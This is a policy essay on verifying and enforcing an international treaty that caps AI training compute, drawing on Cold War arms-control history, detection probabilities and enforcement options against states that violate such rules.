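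### What the cap would do about nuclear and cyber risk

The cap would affect military risk mainly by holding back future general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues worry that more capable AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and give governments a reason to strike first. It could also give many more people the skills to attack a power grid. A treaty that stopped developers from training these models would reduce these dangers without requiring inspections of missile silos or hacking units.

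A cap on training computation would do almost nothing to restrict AI in weapons. A single chip performs about 10<sup>21</sup> operations in a month, which is enough to train many programs that recognise vehicles in video but only a tenth of the amount a developer would have to report. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. The draft treaty even encourages research on specialised applications, including robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general abilities. A drone that picks its own targets could fit that description.

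A government could also automate command of its whole nuclear force and stay far below the cap. Even a fully automatic version of Perimeter would need very little computing.

The cap may be too late for cyber attacks, because models as skilled as GPT-6 Astra already exist. The treaty would limit further training of these models, but none of its articles would stop an intelligence agency from using one to attack a hospital. One article even permits cyber operations to sabotage a forbidden AI project. The plan for building up to the treaty does include a separate promise by the United States and China not to be the first to use AI-driven cyber attacks on power grids, financial systems, healthcare or elections.

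Like a cap on cyber skills, a cap on training computing could still give defenders time to repair their systems. How much time depends on how much more attackers can get out of existing models.

### Computing spent when a model runs

The draft counts only the computing that changes a model's weights, not the computing used to run the finished model. Developers have found that a model often solves harder problems if it can reason for longer, and an attacker can also run thousands of copies. A state with a large data centre could therefore gain a great deal from a permitted model without training it further.

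Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. They argue for stopping early because once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. In 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously require such controls. The results on Zero Energy suggest that this is no longer true, at least for cyber attack. Inspectors can already struggle to tell training from ordinary use. To tell an attack on a network from an authorised test of it, they would have to examine what the model was doing.

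### How falling training costs erode the threshold

The same number of operations can train a better model each year, because researchers keep improving training methods. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> after five years (10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>5</sup>). Sixteen chips, few enough to stay off the register, could perform that many operations in about a week.

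Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computing needed by about as much as two years of typical progress. A steady decline would give treaty officials time to adjust the threshold, but they might learn of a jump only after someone had used it.

In response, the draft restricts the research that produces the savings. It also requires tests of models trained within the limits, so that officials can see how capable a model a given amount of computing can now produce. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change.

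The cap depends mostly on the research ban, which is probably also the hardest part to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to monitor. But they accept that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach unnoticed. If the thresholds were lowered, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues already mention 8 chips as a possible future limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce computing limits, leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which would start to matter if the thresholds kept falling.

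Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computing can remain effective indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before the same abilities spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It cites the view that efficiency gains have made the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations "structurally obsolete", and predicts that governments will eventually have to supplement computing limits with tests of what models can do. Those tests would face the same difficulties as a cap on cyber skills, but testers could at least use a chip register to decide where to look.

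### Objections to the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues argue that the treaty is enforceable because advanced AI still needs large numbers of expensive chips from very few suppliers, and because many people would have to keep a project secret. They say the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if old chips will soon be a tiny share of the total. The draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force against states that break the rules openly.

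These replies are fairly convincing for projects with tens of thousands of chips, but less so for a government that hides 1,000 chips on a military base, where outsiders have the least access and whistleblowers face the greatest risk. The treaty would also work best if states adopted it before anyone built secret data centres, and every year of delay makes the starting inventory less reliable.

Another objection is that the world would lose the benefits of better AI. The paper concedes this, and adds that the United States would give up its lead and that industry and financial markets would suffer. It replies that people could keep using existing models, specialised research in areas such as medicine could continue, and the technical body could approve larger training runs for purposes it considers safe. Its main argument is that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify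 accepting the loss.

Anyone who accepts that figure will find a worldwide halt reasonable. A government that thinks the risk is far lower, and mainly wants to protect its power grid and nuclear command, would be accepting a halt that only partly solves its problem. A ban on breaking into those systems would require it to give up much less, but it would be harder to verify.

Critics also fear that the treaty would concentrate power, because authoritarian governments could misuse the information it would collect about chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people, and that safeguards such as shared control and narrow legal powers could limit abuse.

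That compares the treaty with the worst outcome of having none, and it does not address the imbalance between states. The United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations. A country that left would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. India or France might reasonably object to letting two rivals decide how much computing it may use. Adding members to the council would make the treaty fairer, but each new member would also have a veto.

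### Declaring large runs without capping them

States could begin by telling each other about large training runs without limiting them. Scher and colleagues describe this as an early stage on one possible path to their treaty. The United States and China would give notice before training or releasing a model above an agreed size. Once a year they would also exchange confidential information about their most consequential AI systems, but not the models themselves. This information would include each system's purpose, capabilities, hardware and data centre locations.

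States would accept such an agreement much more readily, because it would not stop anyone from building anything. Part of it would also be easier to verify, since a state that announces a run can show inspectors the chips and the electricity use. Proving that no other run took place anywhere is harder. The threshold could be far above 10<sup>24</sup>, at a level where satellites and intelligence agencies have a good chance of noticing an undeclared run.

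Advance notice of a training run would give other governments some months to strengthen their networks before the model was ready. It would also create a record of declarations that they could compare with their own intelligence, and they would need such a record before they could trust a cap. But notice would not make a dangerous model safe, and it might encourage a rival to speed up its own work or try to steal the model.

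## What states must reveal, and what follows a violation

A government that declares its large training runs without getting a limit in return shows its rivals what it can do, and learns only what they choose to declare. Soviet negotiators objected to similar arrangements early in the Cold War. According to SIPRI, they thought it "tantamount to espionage" to verify military activities without disarmament, while the Americans thought promises to disarm without adequate control were empty. Some version of this dispute arises over all eight rules. A state has to reveal enough for others to believe it is complying, but its rivals may exploit what they learn. If it breaks the rule, someone has to be able to respond.

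### Why states refuse agreements that would help them

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, although rivals that agreed on limits could have kept the same balance of power for less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this in six steps:

1. States arm to get better terms in their disputes. If they could negotiate the same terms without arming, both sides would save the cost.
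2. Each side fears that the other will cheat in secret. This fear cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can dispel it by letting the other side in to look.
3. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. The faster a violator could arm, and the more it would gain, the better the monitoring must be.
4. Inspectors looking for banned weapons also see other things, such as how soldiers guard a base or how few shells it holds. Their government could use this in a war.
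5. Beyond a certain level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. The host will therefore refuse that much access.
6. If the least monitoring that would deter cheating exceeds the most that the host can safely allow, the two sides cannot agree, even though both would be better off.

Suppose a ban requires inspectors to have at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation, but any access that gave them more than a 40 per cent chance would also show them how to destroy the host's air defences. Then no level of access could be acceptable to both governments.

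The argument implies that rivals could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying. A state might still be able to arm overnight, but its rival would know at once and be no worse off than without an agreement, provided it had not let its own defences lapse in the meantime.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes, but that office also protected Saddam's life. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's refusals as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United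 States invaded in 2003.

States also refuse inspection to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might find some stocks of war material at a "dangerously low level". Ministers feared France would then stop believing Britain's promise to help defend it. A government whose military AI works badly might turn inspectors away for the same reason, so a refusal is weak evidence of a violation.

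Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests that the trade-off is common, but it doesn't show that the trade-off decided every negotiation. Domestic politics also matters. Uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of Vaynman's later book.

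A neutral inspectorate would ease the problem if it reported only whether a state had complied, but the host would have to trust that none of the inspectors were spies. An agreement can also exempt the most sensitive sites. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this gap, arguing that Iran might have rejected a stricter agreement and that imperfect monitoring can be enough.

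### Telling military uses from civilian ones

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe predict how hard a technology will be to limit from two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what the equipment looks like, how its owners develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector who examines a highly integrated technology also learns about many other things.

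They applied this to 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. The table gives examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of verification | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that states check from outside or through restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: an agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970: no agreements |

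Long-range missiles became easier to limit. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States asked for inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement more to better spy satellites than to these differences between missiles and space rockets.

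Space technology became harder to limit. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans said they would not use the shuttle as a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to combine both difficulties and conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". They are extrapolating, because their data excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI usually does. They also treat AI as one technology, whereas the eight rules concern different parts of it. A building with 100,000 chips, for example, is easy to find, even if it is hard to tell what the chips are doing.

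Nuclear command fits their scheme badly. It has few uses and no real civilian equivalent, so inspections should reveal little about anything else, but inspectors would need to see the launch procedures, which are what states need to keep secret.

Vaynman and Volpe's alternative is to limit behaviour instead of possession, as some cyber proposals do. Other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

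### When better analysis makes states more secretive

AI could help inspectors by searching satellite images and electricity records for signs of a hidden training run. Daley warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that AI could also make governments less willing to let inspectors see anything.

Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. Operators would send records of chip use to a jointly run technical office. A year of these records could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its computers are, even if a single report might seem harmless. An analyst who combined the records with data on power consumption, hiring and equipment orders might work out when the next model would be ready. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from the data that inspectors store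 today.

In Daley's account, this starts a loop:

1. The host fears what a rival could infer, so it supplies less data.
2. With less data, the rival is less certain that the host is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement point to the uncertainty and demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification needs more access, which makes the host more afraid.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". Engineers would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the host could check what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. The neutron detector for Soviet missiles worked in a similar way, and so would a drone inspection that did not examine the navigation software.

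A sealed device could be limited to reporting whether a training run exceeded the agreed size. Even this can reveal too much if inspectors ask repeatedly. If they could change the threshold each time, they could work out the size of the run quite precisely, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities (2<sup>10</sup>). The treaty would have to fix both the threshold and the number of questions.

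Daley concedes that nobody has shown filterability would work against a hostile state. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but no treaty can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. The loop is a prediction, since no such agreement exists yet. States have escaped similar loops before. In the 1980s the United States asked to inspect nearly any Soviet missile facility at any time, then lowered its demands when officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories.

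### Three inspections or seven

Governments also have to agree on how much uncertainty to accept. In the early 1960s seismometers could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union and had been asking for 12 to 20 inspections a year. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three, believing that an American ambassador had hinted at two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the ambassador had mentioned eight to ten, and offered precautions to keep inspectors from spying on their way to a site.

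By April the two sides were proposing three and seven inspections a year. A joint letter from Kennedy and the British prime minister, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1963), suggested setting a quota for several years instead of one. A newspaper report that month, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the offer at about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors should work, and they never reached a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

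Daley points out that neither number came from seismology. Suppose instruments recorded 50 tremors a year that scientists could not explain, and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. Scientists could calculate these odds and improve them by inspecting the most suspicious tremors, but they could not say which risk a government should accept.

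Nancy Gallagher's history of the test-ban negotiations, *The Politics of Verification*, supports this view. She finds that the assumptions behind American verification policy made a stable agreement harder to reach. Daley draws on her work to argue that "adequate" verification is a political judgement. For example, a state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was and the consequences of being caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither could derive its standard for adequate verification from them.

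The same will happen with AI, because someone can always imagine one more way to hide a model. It would help if governments tested these claims together before they negotiated. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades. A government can also decide that a treaty is worth having despite weak verification. In that case, the Foreign Service Journal (2009) advises American officials to say so openly to the Senate.

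### What earlier treaties asked states to show

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles came closest to solving the trade-off. Its inspectors could count missiles, watch their destruction and monitor one production plant in each country, using a sensor that kept the design of permitted missiles secret. Soviet leaders dropped their objections partly because they concluded that their generals were mostly hiding incompetence. The inspections ended after a set period, after which the two governments relied on their own intelligence.

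New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, shows how the wording of a limit determines what states must reveal. Its predecessor counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had tested it with, so the two sides had to exchange data from test flights. New START instead let inspectors check the declared number of warheads on actual missiles (Carnegie Endowment, 2020), so the parties no longer needed the flight data to verify the limit. A rule on drones could similarly count orders to fire, so that states would not have to reveal their targeting software.

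Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow. Early inspections concentrated on the sites that states declared, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that inspectors repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite the inspections. Governments then negotiated a stronger protocol that makes it easier for inspectors to investigate undeclared sites, using tips from intelligence agencies.

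The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of another. According to NDU Press (2018), no member had ever done so because three-quarters of the executive council can block a request and the accused state can still refuse entry. The voting rule is not a large obstacle, because few violators could win over three-quarters of the council. It is better than the American and Chinese vetoes in the draft treaty on training compute. Members may instead be reluctant to make a public accusation that an inspection might not confirm.

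The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate, partly because its members disagreed about commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, according to Daley.

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest systems: the IAEA's newer protocol, the missile treaties with inspections and the sensor network for nuclear tests. This is encouraging, but states made few known attempts to cheat, and nobody can count violations that were never discovered. Baker also observes that each system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA, for example, began with research reactors. Governments could likewise start with a few declared data centres.

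### The odds of getting caught

Suppose a treaty covers 100 sites, one of which is breaking the rules. Each year inspectors visit ten different sites at random and always recognise a violation when they see it. They have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any year, and over five years the chance is:

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 41 per cent

Now suppose that a violator gains G if it gets through the five years and loses L if inspectors catch it. Cheating is a bad bet if the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

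0.41 × L > 0.59 × G, or L > 1.4 × G

If the violation would be worth $10 billion, the penalty has to cost the violator more than about $14 billion.

The result changes if the violator gets its gain in the first month, perhaps by using a hidden targeting mode at the start of a war. Inspectors make less than one visit a month on average, so they have only about a 0.8 per cent chance of finding the site in time. If victory then puts the violator beyond punishment, L must exceed 119 times G. If other states can still punish it when they discover the violation later, L needs to be only about 2.4 times G. The inspections fail Nitze's test either way, because they come too late to deny the violator its benefit.

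| Case | Chance of detection in time | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Gain after five years | 41% | 1.4 G |
| The same, but inspectors recognise a violation only half the time | 23% | 3.4 G |
| The same as the first case, but intelligence narrows the search to 20 sites | 97% | 0.03 G |
| Gain after one month, no punishment possible afterwards | 0.8% | 119 G |
| The same, with the search narrowed to 20 sites | 4% | 23 G |

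Good intelligence helps more here than extra visits, but it cannot make a rule effective if a state could benefit within weeks of breaking it. Such rules need limits built into hardware, or continuous monitoring.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the violating site is on the inspectors' list, as the IAEA wrongly assumed in Iraq, and that other states punish every violation they detect. If they punished only one in four, the penalty in the first case would have to be four times as large, or almost 6 G.

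### Who could punish a nuclear-armed state

The Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010) sets out George Perkovich and James Acton's view that enforcement is more difficult and more important than verification for a world without nuclear weapons. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States usually avoids confronting violators to protect the negotiating process. An accuser may also have to reveal how it found the evidence, which could help the violator hide better next time.

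| Response | Who could impose it on a nuclear-armed state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any party can raise a complaint | The accused can deny and delay |
| Special inspection | A treaty body can demand one | Only the accused can let inspectors in |
| Suspension | Parties that a serious breach has injured | Relaxes the limits on the violator too |
| Sanctions | The UN Security Council, or states acting alone | Vetoes; costs to the states that impose them |
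| Withdrawal | Any party, for itself | Ends the inspections as well |
| Criminal liability | The state's own courts; in a few cases an international court | Suspects can stay at home |
| Whistleblower protection | The state's own legislature; other states can offer asylum | Weakest in the most secretive states |

**Consultation** works best when the violation develops slowly. NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) includes a case study of a large Soviet radar built near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow it. The United States discovered the radar in 1983, and Moscow admitted the violation only in 1989. The delay did limited harm because the radar never entered service, but six years of talks about a forbidden AI model would be useless if its owner could use the model on the first day.

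A treaty body can ask for a special inspection, but it cannot force a state to let inspectors into a military base. In 1993 North Korea, which did not yet have nuclear weapons, refused a special inspection and announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

**Suspension** and **withdrawal** are available to every party, but they end the restraint that the injured state wanted. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The United States then withheld its own data, so both sides knew less. The United States had left the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2019, after five years of accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia was then free to deploy the missiles openly. Suspension may also be unlawful if the rule protects people,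 because the Vienna Convention makes an exception for humanitarian treaties. One army's use of machines that hunt people would therefore probably not entitle its enemy to use them.

The Security Council can order **sanctions** that every country must apply, but its five permanent members can veto any against themselves. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have no veto, though a permanent member may protect them. The Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006 without making it give up its nuclear weapons. States can also act alone or in groups. If a country broke rules on computing, for example, the countries that supply advanced chips and chip-making machines could stop exporting them to it. This would hurt a country that depended on imports much more than one that made its own.

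A treaty on AI could require its members to impose **criminal liability** on engineers and officers who violate it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for the activities it forbids. That would matter in a country with independent prosecutors, but a government that ordered the violation would be unlikely to prosecute the people who obeyed. The International Criminal Court can try war crimes committed on a member's territory even if the suspect's country, like the United States, Russia or China, has not joined. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023 but has no police to arrest him. It also has no jurisdiction over breaches that are not international crimes, such as training a model larger than the treaty allows.

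**Whistleblower protection** helps detect violations rather than punish them. The world learned of most of Iraq's hidden biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 over a family dispute. He returned the following year, and Saddam's men killed him. A treaty could require each party to protect people who report violations, but the parties most likely to cheat would ignore this. Offers of asylum and money from other governments would probably persuade more people to speak.

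Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections and then the suspension of reciprocal market access. The injured state could suspend that access itself, so no veto would protect the violator. Officials would also find a small penalty easier to impose than a large one, which matters if they tend to ignore violations. But small penalties suit violations such as late declarations and refused visits, and would not deter a government that expected to win a war by committing the violation.
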